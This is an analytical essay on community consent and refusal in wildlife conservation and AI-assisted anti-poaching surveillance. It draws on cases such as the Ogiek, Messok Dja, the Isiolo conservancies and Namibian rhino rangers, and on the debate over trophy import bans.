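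This is the most convincing reading because it explains why the drafters used two kinds of wording. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge how serious the impact is, and a state or funder that wants the project may call the impact minor. That happened at Messok Dja, where the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) helped to fund the project. UNDP's *Final Investigation Report* (2020) describes how the project's risk assessment assumed that indigenous people would only benefit. The assessment therefore concluded that nobody needed to seek their consent, while noting that it had not been possible to consult them.

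### Communities that the Declaration does not cover

The Declaration does not define indigenous peoples. Article 33 gives them the right to determine their own identity and membership, and UN bodies usually also look for a distinct culture, a long attachment to particular land and a history of exclusion. The Ogiek, the Waata of Tsavo and the Baka of the Congo Basin, all traditionally hunter-gatherers, fit this description. Most farmers and shopkeepers around Queen Elizabeth National Park probably don't, though a camera would photograph them too.

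The distinction can also divide a village. REDD-Monitor's *UNDP investigation confirms that WWF funded ecoguards beat up indigenous peoples* (2020) quotes a resident of Zouoba, near Messok Dja, who said that the village's Baka and Bantu inhabitants refused the park together. A designer who asked only the Baka would have missed the Bantu inhabitants' refusal.

Other residents have to rely on more general law. Kenya's constitution makes public participation a principle of government and protects community land, whether or not the community calls itself indigenous. The 2018 UN declaration on the rights of peasants calls on states to consult peasants in good faith but does not require their consent. Data protection law gives people some control over photographs of themselves, but less when the photographs are used for police work. Uganda's 2019 act, for instance, allows officials to process personal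 data without consent to prevent or prosecute offences, and anti-poaching cameras are used for that purpose.

Designers can require consent even if the law doesn't yet do so. Their agreement with the wildlife authority can state that they will supply the software only if every resident consents, or at least every village where it will be used.

### The Endorois and the Ogiek

In the 1970s Kenya removed the Endorois, a herding people, from the land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in 2009 that the government had presented the reserve to the Endorois as settled and given them no part in shaping it. The Commission applied the Saramaka standard, under which a project with a major impact needs consent, and recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and share the reserve's revenue. Kenya set up a task force in 2014,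 but ten years after the decision the Endorois still had no title to the land.

The commission can only make recommendations, so the Ogiek case went to the African Court, whose judgments are binding. The Ogiek number about 52,000 and come from the Mau Forest in western Kenya. In October 2009 the government gave them 14 days to leave. The court ruled in their favour in 2017 and rejected the argument that protecting the forest required their removal, according to The Standard's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to pay them 157.85 million shillings, about $1.2 million, and to give them collective title to their land within two years.

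Kenya did neither. Claridge reports that armed forest and wildlife guards burned houses and drove out more than 700 Ogiek in late 2023. Claridge was the community's lead counsel for much of the case, but the court's findings also go against the government. In its December 2025 order in *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya*, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that the state had not titled the land or shown any steps towards paying the money. The government produced attendance lists to prove that it had consulted the Ogiek. The judges accepted that some consultation had taken place but held that it fell short, because consultation must be meaningful, continuous and suited to the people's own way of making decisions. A designer who offers an attendance list as proof of consent has the same problem, because the list shows only who came to the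 meeting.

Kenya had until 4 June 2026 to submit a detailed plan. In September 2026, Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE's *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) still reported that the judgments had not been carried out in full. Kenya's National Treasury has taken a step towards paying the award by publishing draft regulations for a fund to hold it and inviting public comment, according to Sayagie's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund*. The government had already said at the 2025 hearing that the fund needed public participation, but Claridge points out that it never explained why the public must be consulted before victims receive money that a court has awarded them. Consultation can be used to delay what a community has won, as well as to hear from it.

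Separately, the government paid 200,000 shillings each to 13,000 people evicted from the forest in Narok South, and President William Ruto declared the matter closed, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (2026). The payments totalled 2.6 billion shillings, more than sixteen times the unpaid award, so a lack of money does not easily explain the delay in paying that award. The payments also do not give the Ogiek title to the forest.

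The Ogiek's ten communities have settled their boundaries, started to map them and agreed on bylaws to protect the forest once they own it, so they have not refused conservation. Obare reports in *Ogiek's fight for community land rights* that a related community at Chepkitale won back its ancestral land rights in a separate case.

### Messok Dja

The proposed protected area at Messok Dja covered 1,456 square kilometres. WWF and its contractors approached 67 communities, and three declined to take part. Mapping with residents showed that 36 communities used land inside the boundaries. Koné and Perram visited 18 directly affected communities in 2019 and found that all of them opposed any overlap with their land, and eight opposed the protected area entirely.

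The other ten might therefore have accepted a smaller one. But WWF kept the proposed boundaries while it continued negotiating, instead of leaving out the disputed land until its users agreed, so a village could object and still find its land on the map at the next meeting. Koné and Perram concluded that the process could never meet the standard with those boundaries. They recommended either dropping the proposal and starting again with the communities, or redrawing it to exclude all community land.

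Six Baka communities complained to UNDP in August 2018. The wider conservation project had a budget of $23.8 million, much of it from companies and other organisations, and UNDP administered $4.1 million. UNDP's investigators visited in February 2019, and the project was suspended the next month. The investigators reported credible testimony, some of it from government sources, that armed ecoguards had attacked and threatened Baka people. UNDP had paid for the ecoguards' training, uniforms and daily allowances through WWF. WWF said that it was appalled by the allegations but that the draft report did not reflect the current situation.

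The investigators wanted UNDP to prepare a plan with the Baka and set up a way for them to complain. UNDP's *Case File SECU0009* lists the case as closed. The complaint had led to an inquiry and revealed that consent was missing, but closing the case did not decide the future of the protected area, because only the Congolese government could create or abandon it.

### Isiolo and the two-thirds rule

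Kenya's Environment and Land Court relied mostly on national law when it closed the Biliqo Bulesa and Cherab conservancies in January 2025. Nobody had registered the land in the community's name, but the court held that the constitution protected the residents' customary rights. The Northern Rangelands Trust had followed its own guide to setting up conservancies, but the court said the guide had no legal force outside the organisation. The Kenya Wildlife Service told the court that it had never registered a conservancy in the county. The trust also produced no certificates of appointment for its armed rangers.

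The judges awarded no damages because they did not think a handful of petitioners should receive money on behalf of the thousands of people with a stake in more than 300,000 hectares. Instead, they ordered the county to help register the land, which would put the community in a stronger position to negotiate with the next organisation that wants to use it.

Kenyan law also requires that any agreement with an investor in community land be approved by two-thirds of adult members, at an assembly where two-thirds of the community's adults are present. In a community of 900 adults, at least 600 would have to attend. If approval requires two-thirds of all adults, all 600 would have to vote yes. If it requires two-thirds of those present, 400 votes would be enough, or 44% of the adults. On either reading, 301 adults could block an agreement by not attending.

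It's unclear whether an AI project would count as an investment. A company that paid to install sensors might well be an investor, while a university that lent them for free might not. But the rule shows that a legislature can define community consent precisely enough for a court to check.

The ruling also affects a scheme that sells carbon credits to companies such as Netflix and Meta, because Biliqo Bulesa supplied about a fifth of the credits, according to allAfrica. Nyongesa (2026), in *Unregistered Community Land is Not a Blank Cheque*, treats the ruling as a landmark for climate finance as well as land rights. Criticism of the trust continued after the judgment, and FIDH's *Used for tourism and Big Tech's carbon credit projects* (2025) accuses it of restricting residents' access to land.

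### How communities refuse

A formal vote is the clearest way for a community to refuse, but few communities beside parks get one. *Stealth Game* (Mittal and Moloo, 2021), a highly critical report on the Northern Rangelands Trust, describes what people in northern Kenya did instead. Turkana's county government expelled the trust in 2016. In West Pokot, 555 residents went to court over a ten-year agreement that the county had signed with the trust and two conservancies, and in March 2021 they won a temporary order that stopped anyone from mapping their land. The people of Gafarsa held a demonstration. Samburu elders from four counties wrote to donors asking them to stop their funding.

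These methods put pressure on different parts of a project. The Turkana government could make the trust leave, and the elders were trying to cut off its funding. The demonstrators could only make their opposition visible, which helps if someone with power notices.

An AI system also needs data, and that gives residents another way to refuse. Villagers can stop reporting poachers, hunters can hand back GPS units, and herders can decline to have their cattle tagged. Some may give false information, which does more damage than withholding it because the designers may not notice. If a system depends on residents' reports, a boycott can ruin it even if no meeting is ever held. A boycott would have little effect on a patrol model trained on rangers' own records, so residents have the least power over systems that monitor them without their help.

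A few people can sabotage a project, so designers should not treat sabotage as proof that most of the community opposes it. The villagers around Corbett who burned camera traps had a grievance that many others shared, but a few thieves could have done similar damage.

Refusal is hardest to recognise when people say nothing. Residents may stay away from a consultation because they object, are busy or have learned that officials ignore them.

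### Can silence or continued use count as consent?

Silence sometimes means agreement. If the chair of a committee asks whether anyone objects to meeting on Tuesday and nobody speaks, the members have agreed to Tuesday. The philosopher A. John Simmons has set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their consent and how long they have to object. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm them.

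If a wildlife authority pinned a notice in English to the door of a district office and received no comments in a month, that silence would be poor evidence of consent. Many residents would not have seen the notice, the office might be a day's walk away, and anyone who objected to anti-poaching cameras might draw attention to themselves. The authority could do better by announcing the plan in the local language at markets and in churches, and by letting people object anonymously. Even then, silence would be weak evidence of consent to anything as intrusive as photographing people on their way to collect firewood, because the authority could have asked them directly.

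In Isiolo, the trust argued that the petitioners had declined to take part. Even if there had been proper meetings and the petitioners had boycotted them, staying away from a meeting about a project is more likely to express opposition than agreement. The three communities that declined to take part at Messok Dja had certainly not said yes.

Continued use is no better as evidence of consent when people have no real alternative. David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Similarly, a woman who passes a camera every morning on the only path to the firewood has not consented to it by walking past.

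If a farmer signs up for text alerts about elephants, and the same cameras also send rangers pictures of her neighbours, her use of the alerts does not show that she accepts the sending of the pictures. The designers could test whether she does by also offering the alerts without the pictures. If she still chooses the combined system, that is some evidence that she agrees to it, but not that her neighbours do.

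People who once agreed may also remain in a project that has disappointed them. Lesorogol (2022), in *Community conservancies fall short of promised gains for locals*, studied Samburu communities that had set aside 10% to 25% of their land for wildlife, expecting benefits in return. Members reported little income, and conflict with wild animals had increased, but they liked having guards who kept other people's livestock off the grass. Their continued membership does not show whether they would accept the same terms again. The only way to know is to ask them, and an agreement with an end date would ensure that this happens.

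### Māori speech recordings

Communities can also refuse AI companies by withholding data. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech from volunteers in ten days to build transcription software. It kept control of the recordings when outside companies wanted them, and it used them to build its own tools. But withholding its own archive could not stop OpenAI from training its Whisper speech-recognition model partly on Māori audio that other people had put online.

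## When a community's refusal may be overridden

A community that withholds its data can make a project harder, but an authority with its own rangers and cameras can often go ahead anyway. An override is a decision to do so, on the ground that something else matters more than the refusal. A wildlife authority that put cameras on forest paths after a village had refused them might defend itself like this:

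1. Something of great moral weight is at stake, such as the survival of elephants.
2. The cameras would protect it.
3. No less intrusive measure would protect it as well.
4. The burden on residents is proportionate to what the cameras would achieve.
5. The authority has the right to make this decision.

Courts in many countries use a similar test when a government restricts someone's rights. The argument needs all five premises, so small doubts add up. An official who is 80% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true (0.8⁵).

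### The claims of animals

An elephant can suffer, and it has more to lose from a hunt than any of the villagers deciding whether to allow it. In *Just preservation* (2019), Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Lynn argue that conservation by consensus has too long ignored animals, young people and future generations. They would rather have courts weigh these interests against those of the adults who now use nature. On this view, a village's unanimous agreement would not be enough to make elephant hunting acceptable.

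They also want people to consider the interests of individual animals rather than those of species. If each animal matters for its own sake, a common antelope in a snare has about as strong a claim to protection as a rare one, and hunting is hard to justify even where a park's herds are growing. If the species matters, killing one elephant out of several thousand does little harm, while killing one of the last ten is a disaster. Lynch and Blumstein (2020) try to connect the two views. They think protecting a population's potential to evolve can serve the collective interests of its members, especially if we count members not yet born.

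A government that lets farmers slaughter cattle cannot easily claim that an antelope's life matters enough to justify overriding a village's refusal. It needs a reason that applies to the antelope and not to the cow, such as rarity. People who object to killing either animal avoid this inconsistency, but few wildlife authorities share their view.

Other philosophers doubt that including more interests will settle much. Palmer and Fischer (2019) point to deep conflicts between people and animals, between present and future people, and between one animal and another, as when elephants knock down trees that other animals need. Without a way to rank the claims, a court hearing them all might never reach a decision. Paez agrees that animals are owed justice but would include only sentient beings, and thinks nature is probably harmful to them overall. He concludes that people who preserve nature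 for future generations should also modify it as far as practicable. Few park managers want to do that, but concern for animals' welfare doesn't automatically support keeping a park as it is.

### Future people and distant admirers

Attfield (2019) objects that *Just preservation* overlooks the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit raised. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. Suppose an authority lets elephants die out, and a villager's great-granddaughter, born in 2090, regrets that she will never see one. If the authority had saved the elephants, her parents might never have met, so she cannot say that its decision left her worse off. The same is true of animals not yet conceived.

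This doesn't make extinction harmless. A world in which future people can see elephants may be better than one in which a different set of people cannot, even if no particular person is worse off. But a loss that falls on no particular person is harder to compare with that of a farmer who lost maize this year.

Many people who live far from any elephant also want elephants to survive. Suppose ten million of them would each pay £1 a year to keep a herd alive. That would be an excellent reason to collect the £10 million and offer it to the people who live beside the herd, but a much weaker reason to keep the money and put up cameras that those people have refused.

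Critics suspect that outsiders are imposing their tastes. Hare and colleagues (2024) asked people in cities in the United States, Britain and South Africa to judge descriptions of trophy hunts. Respondents found zebra hunts more acceptable than elephant hunts, which could reflect a concern for rarer animals or just a fondness for elephants. Many also cared about residents, since respondents were more willing to accept a hunt if local people got the meat.

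The first premise is best supported when a species may go extinct, because extinction is irreversible and most of these views give some reason to prevent it.

### Would the project work against the residents' wishes?

The field tests of PAWS did not measure whether wildlife recovered, and a large improvement in finding snares can still leave most of them in place. If rangers find 10% of the snares in a forest, and software helps them find 30% more than before, they will find 13% and miss 87%.

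An override can also reduce protection. Suppose residents' tips lead to 15 arrests a year and the cameras would lead to 10. If the cameras make residents so angry that they stop talking to rangers, arrests fall from 15 to 10. Staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority believe that people report poachers only to rangers they trust. An authority considering an override should therefore predict how the cameras would perform in a village that did not want them, which it can't learn from a pilot in a village that welcomes them.

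### Community rangers and rhinos in Namibia

If patrols by residents would protect the animals about as well, the third premise is false. The best-documented case comes from north-west Namibia, where herders share 25,000 square kilometres of dry, rugged land with critically endangered black rhinos. *Pathways to more inclusive and effective black rhino conservation* (Muntifering, Beytell and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a decade of ranger patrols there. The rangers work for communal conservancies, which are residents' organisations with rights to manage wildlife and earn money from it. In 2011 the conservancies' leaders committed their game guards to monitoring rhinos. They asked a charity, Save the Rhino Trust, to train the guards instead of hiring more trackers of its own.

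The rangers track rhinos on foot, identify each animal and record it in SMART. They earn bonuses for good work. Tour companies pay the conservancies for rhino-tracking trips, which brought in more than $1 million between 2014 and 2019. The number of conservancy rangers grew from 16 in 2012 to 95 in 2023, and the share of patrol sectors that they and their partners covered each month rose from 25% to 90%.

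Over the same period, illegal hunting of rhinos fell by more than 90%. Nearly 60% of the cases from 2013 to 2023 happened in the first two years. From 2020 to 2023 poachers killed four rhinos, or five according to another passage in the paper. Better detection makes the fall more credible. Rangers found the most recent carcasses within a day or two, compared with an average of 170 days in the early years, so they probably haven't missed many recent killings.

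The cause of the fall in poaching is harder to establish. Muntifering and colleagues used process tracing, which means checking whether each step in a programme's theory of change happened. They rated the evidence for each of 14 expected results as green, yellow or red. They rated the growth in rangers and patrols green, and the conservancies' investment in the programme red, because the conservancies paid for more rangers but left most other expenses to their partners. They rated the fall in poaching yellow because they had not tested rival explanations.

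Several things could explain why poaching dropped in 2015. That year, one or two armed police officers joined each ranger team, and the rangers began to patrol on foot instead of by vehicle. Late in the year, a separate scheme began to pay informers. The study had no comparison area, and it measured the fall from a peak, after which poaching might have declined anyway. Muntifering and colleagues think that the police mainly kept the rangers safe and that paying informers had little effect. They may be right, but they also designed and ran the programme. *Science for Success* (2020) had already criticised professionals in Namibia's community conservation programme for publishing papers that mostly showed success and seemed to disregard the writers' conflicts of interest.

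Leaders of the Namibian conservancies asked for the training, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a community that wanted no rhino protection at all. It does give an authority a strong reason to offer residents paid work protecting rhinos, and a say in how it is run, before claiming that only surveillance will work. Such an offer may not help with more destructive animals. Lions in the same region have declined since 2015, largely because people killed them after attacks on livestock.

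### When outside enforcement is needed

Police made 38 arrests in the Namibian study area. The records listed a home town for only eight suspects, none of them local. If most poachers came from elsewhere, giving residents jobs and respect could encourage them to report strangers, but someone would still have to arrest the strangers.

Biggs, Cooney and colleagues, in *Developing a theory of change for a community-based response*, generally favour working with communities but expect many of them to need outside help against well-armed gangs, whom a village scout with a radio cannot stop. They also warn that other work can replace poaching only if ordinary income can come close to what the illegal product earns. A tailoring course may tempt someone who sells antelope meat, but it will hardly compete with rhino horn. They call the evidence for such alternative-livelihood schemes patchy and weak.

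The same paper cites research in which a country's control of corruption was a good predictor of how its elephants and black rhinos were doing. That supports honest enforcement more than additional enforcement, because a corrupt ranger can sell a better forecast to poachers. These are arguments and correlations, and Biggs and colleagues did not measure what happens to wildlife when a government adds or withdraws patrols.

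The argument for outside enforcement is strongest where armed strangers are after something very valuable. But residents may welcome the police in that situation, so there may be no refusal to override. In the Kenyan FLoD pilots, residents generally thought heavy penalties were fair. Even where an authority needs police to stop an ivory gang, it still has to show separately that it needs to photograph everyone who walks to the well.

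### Weighing the burden

Only the benefit that an intrusive measure adds over a less intrusive one counts towards justifying it. Suppose poachers would kill ten rhinos a year if nobody intervened, patrols by residents would save eight, and compulsory cameras would save nine. When the authority weighs the cameras' benefit against their burden, it may count only one rhino a year. If only thirty rhinos are left, saving one more a year may be enough to justify a camera at a remote waterhole.

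The burden on residents depends heavily on what happens after an alert. A system that produces six false alarms a day produces 2,190 a year. Residents lose some privacy if a ranger glances at each picture and deletes it. But if each alarm sends armed men after a woman carrying firewood, it is hard to think of any number of snares prevented that would justify the harm.

It also matters whether the authority can undo the harm. It can take the cameras down after two years, but a family forced off their land may never be able to return. A project that burdens people who already lose crops to elephants also needs a better justification than one that burdens tour companies, which profit from the animals.

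### Who has the authority to override?

Caring about elephants does not give anyone the right to override a village's refusal. A woman who sees that her neighbour's dog is starving may report him, but she may not install a camera in his kitchen. In an emergency, she might be justified in breaking a window to save the dog. That exception does not cover forest cameras, because they take months to plan, which leaves time to take the matter to a legitimate authority.

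Researchers at a foreign university therefore can't override a refusal on their own authority. They can only help a government to do it, and they should first ask whether that government has the right. It has a good claim if its parliament is elected and an independent court has heard the residents. A law alone is not enough. *CBNRM and landscape approaches to conservation in Kunene Region, post-Independence* recounts how a 1975 ordinance in Namibia, then under South African rule, relaxed hunting prohibitions for white settler farmers but kept them for African residents of communal land. An official who enforced that ban was acting legally, but he could not have given a hunter a good reason for treating him differently from a white farmer.

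In a current dispute in Tanzania, two presidential commissions endorsed a plan in 2026 to relocate Maasai communities from the Ngorongoro Conservation Area, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026). The government says the moves are voluntary and necessary to curb environmental damage. It needs the claim of necessity to justify them only if they are not voluntary. In that case, a court that could rule against the president would be a better judge of the claim than a commission the president appointed.

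### The dispute over hunting trophies

Trophy hunters pay to shoot an animal legally and keep part of it, such as the tusks. The dispute over trophy hunting is a well-documented case of outsiders trying to stop something that many southern African communities and governments want to continue, though it involves neither poaching nor AI. Campaigners in Europe mostly try to ban hunters from bringing trophies home.

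The conservancies have a lot of money at stake. NACSO (2020), an association that supports them, put Namibia's trophy fees at an average of £1.4 million a year over eight years. The fees help pay for 446 game guards, who protect wildlife from poachers and help residents when elephants raid crops or lions kill cattle. A trophy animal brings in 20 to 50 times as much as one sold for meat, according to a report covered in Namibian Sun's *Proposed UK trophy ban hypocritical racist report warns* (2023). Nearby residents may also eat the meat. Traill and colleagues (2024) note that losing such meat was one reason communities opposed Botswana's former hunting ban.

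Six African governments raised concerns about a British bill to ban imports of hunting trophies. Namibia's environment minister, Pohamba Shifeta, called the bill a "regressive step towards neo-colonialism" in a letter. An MP quoted the letter in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Hunting Trophies (Import Prohibition) Bill*. Mokgweetsi Masisi, then president of Botswana, said in The Monitor's *Treacherous bill an insult to us*, "I wish I had a vote in that House of Commons."

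Africans also argued for the ban. In a letter published by Humane Society International (2023), African experts and leaders urged the House of Lords to pass the bill. They said the British academics campaigning against it did not represent the many scientists and community members who live and work across the continent. African community leaders have also joined a coalition that wants the United Nations to abolish trophy hunting, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *JGI joins a historic global coalition to abolish trophy hunting*. The hunters are mostly outsiders too. The Land's *Hunting Africa* describes a plan to expand the hunting business in Africa with the backing of Safari Club International, an American hunters' organisation.

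### What residents think of trophy hunting

Interviewers questioned people from conservancies in small groups while consulting the conservancies on an elephant management plan. Current Conservation's *Rural Namibians respond to anti-hunting campaigns* and Mongabay's *UK trophy hunting import ban not supported by rural Africans* (2022) both present the results as local opposition to anti-hunting campaigners. Most of the people interviewed worked for a conservancy or sat on its committee. They knew what it is like to live beside elephants and where the hunting money goes, but they also ran organisations that depend on it. Mongabay's commentary acknowledges that the sample was small and did not cover every opinion.

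Broader surveys have addressed related questions. *Investigating the effects of community-based conservation on attitudes towards wildlife in Namibia* covered more than 400 residents of 18 conservancies, some of which earned a large income from hunting, some from tourism, and some little from either. But it measured attitudes to wildlife, and people who like elephants can still disagree about import bans. In *Community perspectives of empowerment from trophy hunting tourism*, Thomsen, Lendelvo and colleagues (2022) asked people in Namibia's Bwabwata National Park whether trophy hunting helped or hindered their empowerment. They caution that trophy hunting can harm local people and cause serious governance problems.

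In northern Tanzania, a Maasai alliance has reached the opposite conclusion from the Namibian conservancies. It held conversations with 652 people from 24 villages and presented a tourism plan in Geneva on 3 November 2026. The plan calls for an end to trophy hunting in Tanzania and import bans abroad, according to Wild beim Wild's *Maasai demand ban on trophy hunting in Tanzania* (2026). Wild beim Wild campaigns against hunting, and the 652 participants did not necessarily all want a ban. Still, the Tanzanian government, one of the six that objected to the British bill, did not speak for all of its rural citizens.

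The Namibians and the Maasai may disagree about little besides hunting. Namibian conservancies sign contracts with hunting companies and keep the fees, while Maasai communities face eviction to make way for conservation and tourism. Both groups could want control of their land and a fair share of what visitors pay, but the Namibians could see trophy hunting as a help and the Maasai could see it as a threat.

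### Import bans in late 2026

Belgium voted in January 2024 to ban imports of hunting trophies from lions, elephants, rhinos and other rare or threatened animals, according to Reuters' *Belgium bans hunting trophy imports, activists want Europe to follow*. The vote was unanimous, but Belga's *Wildlife organisations oppose Belgian ban on importing hunting trophies* reports that WWF-Belgium did not favour the ban and that the European Commission thought well-managed trophy hunting could benefit biodiversity. Belgium's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the ban in December 2025 (*Judgment 175/2025*).

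Britain still has no ban on importing hunting trophies. The House of Commons passed a bill that never became law, and David Reed, a Conservative MP, introduced another, the UK Parliament's *Hunting Trophies (Import Prohibition) Bill* (2025), in January 2025. A motion from UK Parliament (2026) cites a consultation in which 86% of more than 44,000 respondents wanted a total ban, though people who choose to answer a consultation usually feel more strongly than the rest of the public. ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy import ban* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government disclosed it had issued 41 import permits since July 2024, with African elephants at the top of the list. A month later, according to ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy ban timing* (2026), MPs heard that the government would introduce a ban when parliamentary time allowed and could not impose a moratorium before then. In Australia,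 Born Free (2026), a wildlife charity, cites a survey in which most people wanted their government to keep its promise to extend existing restrictions.

### Is an import ban an override?

A country may normally decide what crosses its own border. A British ban would coerce British hunters, not Namibian villagers, and refusing to buy something does not override the person who made it. But supporters of the ban want to end hunts in other people's countries, and residents there would lose income without a vote. Masisi would have no claim under the coercion test for who belongs to an affected community, but he would have a good one under the interests test. Parliament could have met that claim at least partly by consulting the conservancies first.

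Britain's 41 permits in about 27 months amount to roughly 18 a year, so a ban in Britain alone would save few animals and cost the conservancies little. If every importing country followed, Namibia's conservancies could lose most of their £1.4 million a year, and somebody else would have to pay the game guards. Whether more elephants would then survive depends on whether tourists or donors replaced the money. Campaigners and hunters both claim to know whether they would.

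Britain already issues permits, so it also has the less intrusive option of refusing them for any hunt that residents had not agreed to or did not profit from. Such a rule would let Namibian conservancies continue and would support the Maasai villages that want the hunters gone. Officials would have to check each community's agreement, but this is possible for 18 permits a year. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an elephant for a trophy would still object, since the elephant dies whether or not the villagers are paid. Justifying a total ban therefore requires a strong version of the first premise, in which the individual animal's life outweighs whatever residents gain.

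### Five versions of the elephant hunt

The original elephant-hunting scenario leaves open why people hunt, how many elephants there are and whether everyone in the community agrees. These details can strengthen or weaken the case for overriding its refusal.

| Version | Premise that changes most | Case for an override |
|---|---|---|
| Families hunt for meat | Proportionate burden | Weaker |
| Farmers kill elephants that raid crops | No less intrusive means | Weaker |
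| A few households sell ivory | Proportionate burden | Stronger, but only against the sellers |
| The species is close to extinction | Great moral weight | Stronger, if the project works |
| A local minority asks for protection | Authority to decide | Stronger for measures that protect the minority |

If families eat the elephants, stopping the hunt takes food from them, and the authority has to count hunger as part of the burden. It could reduce the burden by providing other meat or fish. Traill and colleagues found little research on this option for communities that now get meat from trophy hunts. A hunter who values the hunt itself would lose something even then, but his family would still have food.

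A farmer who kills an elephant in her maize mainly wants to protect her crop. A fence or a night-time alarm could save both the crop and the elephant, so an authority that has tried neither cannot claim to have no gentler option. If the elephant charges her in the dark, killing it may be self-defence, and no reasonable authority would punish her for that.

Now suppose that five of the village's 300 households sell ivory. The other 295 lose nothing when the trade stops and may gain if tourists come. The sellers lose income, but earning it uses up animals that their neighbours also have an interest in. Legal work can rarely pay as much as ivory, so arrests may be necessary. However, cameras on the paths would photograph people from all 300 households to catch the sellers in five. The police could investigate the sellers and their buyers instead.

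Poaching does more harm when a population is close to extinction. A population of 20,000 elephants that grows by 5% a year gains 1,000 animals, so it still grows if hunters kill 50. A herd of 40 with the same growth rate gains two, so it shrinks to 37 if hunters kill five. The authority could argue that even a small chance of saving the last herd justifies a great deal, but that argument supports every method that might work, including patrols by residents, and it doesn't make an ineffective camera more likely to work. The last herd would also suffer most if angry residents stopped reporting strangers.

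In the last version, 30 of the 300 households oppose the hunt and ask the authority for help. If hunters have threatened to shoot them for talking to rangers, the authority must protect them as it would any other citizens, however the rest of the village votes. If they only want the elephants to live, their request shows that outsiders aren't the only people who want this, but it doesn't entitle them to have the other 270 households watched. The authority could put cameras around the homes and fields of those who asked, pointed away from their neighbours' paths. It should also check who first suggested the request, because an agency that can offer jobs can usually find 30 households willing to ask for its cameras.

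## Deciding whether to stop, redesign, hand over or proceed

Even where a government may override a village's refusal, the researchers who write its software have to decide whether to help. Most designers face a similar decision much earlier, before anyone has refused, when they have more choices. Bondi and colleagues advise designers to consult the community early. Stark differences in priorities may then keep a project from starting, which saves the expense of ending it later. They also want the partners to agree at the outset that community representatives, like the designers, can end the project. If discussion doesn't resolve the differences, the designers may have to stop.

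### What the stopping rule leaves open

The rule does not settle who the representatives are, and that choice can determine whether a project continues. Suppose six groups can each end a project, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one ends it is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If only a single chief has that power, the chance falls to 10%, but the women and the herders can no longer end the project. It would be better for each group to control the part of the project that affects it. Women could then have the cameras removed from their paths without ending the crop alarms in the farmers' fields.

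It is also unclear when discussion has failed. Designers who want to continue a project can always propose another meeting, as WWF did at Messok Dja while leaving the disputed boundaries in place. Designers could agree with residents beforehand to stop after, say, two rounds of meetings and one redesign. The numbers are arbitrary, but a limit prevents designers from outlasting their opponents.

Ending the project may not end the surveillance. After the researchers leave, a wildlife authority can keep running the cameras, and anyone can download the PAWS code. Unless the designers' contract with the authority covers shutdown, residents can only make the designers leave. The contract should therefore say who will switch the system off, who will pay to take the cameras down and what will happen to the pictures.

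Bondi and colleagues also advise the research team to discuss in advance what would make it leave, such as discovering that the problem needs skills the team lacks, and to deploy the system in stages. Germany does this on its test routes for self-driving cars, loosening the limits on the cars once they meet certain criteria. A camera project could start at three remote waterholes and move to a village path only if nobody had misused the pictures and the people who walk there agreed. Each stage would give residents another chance to refuse before the designers had spent much more.

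### Why a refusal counts for more than a request

Suppose a village has no objection to drones but asks the designers for one that finds elephants to hunt. The designers may decline, even if every resident supports the request. Residents who refuse a project are asking to be left alone, but this request would require the designers' work. Similarly, an adult patient can refuse an operation but cannot make a surgeon remove a healthy leg. The argument from self-determination also applies to designers, who should have a say in how they use their own skills.

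The asymmetry is consistent with the definition of social good that Bondi and colleagues give, which makes a community's agreement necessary but not sufficient.

The freedom to decline has limits. Designers who collected a farmer's crop records by promising her an elephant alarm owe her the alarm. A wildlife authority has duties that a programmer lacks, so it cannot ignore an elephant in her maize just because it would rather look for snares. Designers should also give their real reason for declining. If a computer scientist turns down work on fences because it is boring, and not because of a moral objection, the village needs to know so that it can ask somebody else.

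A utilitarian would reject the asymmetry, because leaving a farmer without an alarm can do as much harm as photographing someone against her will. The asymmetry does favour leaving things as they are, even when a farmer loses a harvest every year. If no one else could build her alarm, and it would take these designers a week, they would find it hard to defend refusing. Refusing is much easier to defend when the request would make them take part in something they think seriously wrong.

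### Four outcomes

Once designers know why people object, they can stop, redesign the system, hand control to the community or proceed.

| Outcome | When it fits | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The two sides have no aim in common, or hardly anyone wants the system | Closure of two conservancies in Isiolo, Kenya, which did not involve AI |
| Redesign | People rank the aims differently, or a trial has shown that the design won't work | HireVue's software for screening job applicants |
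| Hand over | People would accept the tool but distrust whoever runs it | Wildlife cameras in West Arnhem, Australia |
| Proceed | No serious objection remains, or an override is justified | A chatbot that answers farmers' questions |

The Isiolo conservancies closed because a court ordered it. It is harder to find cases where designers dropped an AI system because residents refused it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that people are less likely to publish evidence about systems that never appeared.

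They also mention HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest. That change could satisfy applicants who objected only to the facial analysis, but not those who didn't want software judging them at all. Similarly, moving cameras to the edge of the fields could satisfy a farmer but not a hunter who rejects the project's whole aim.

A project can have several outcomes at once. An authority might remove the cameras from a path, let farmers run the ones beside their fields and keep running the ones at a waterhole itself.

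### Community control in West Arnhem

The Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia is an example of community control of wildlife AI. According to KKT's *Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area*, its monitoring programme began in 2017 at the request of the area's Traditional Owners, the Nawarddeken, who wanted to increase the numbers of small mammals. Motion-sensing cameras photograph animals at up to 60 sites, and Indigenous rangers combine the results with local knowledge to decide, among other things, where and how to burn the land.

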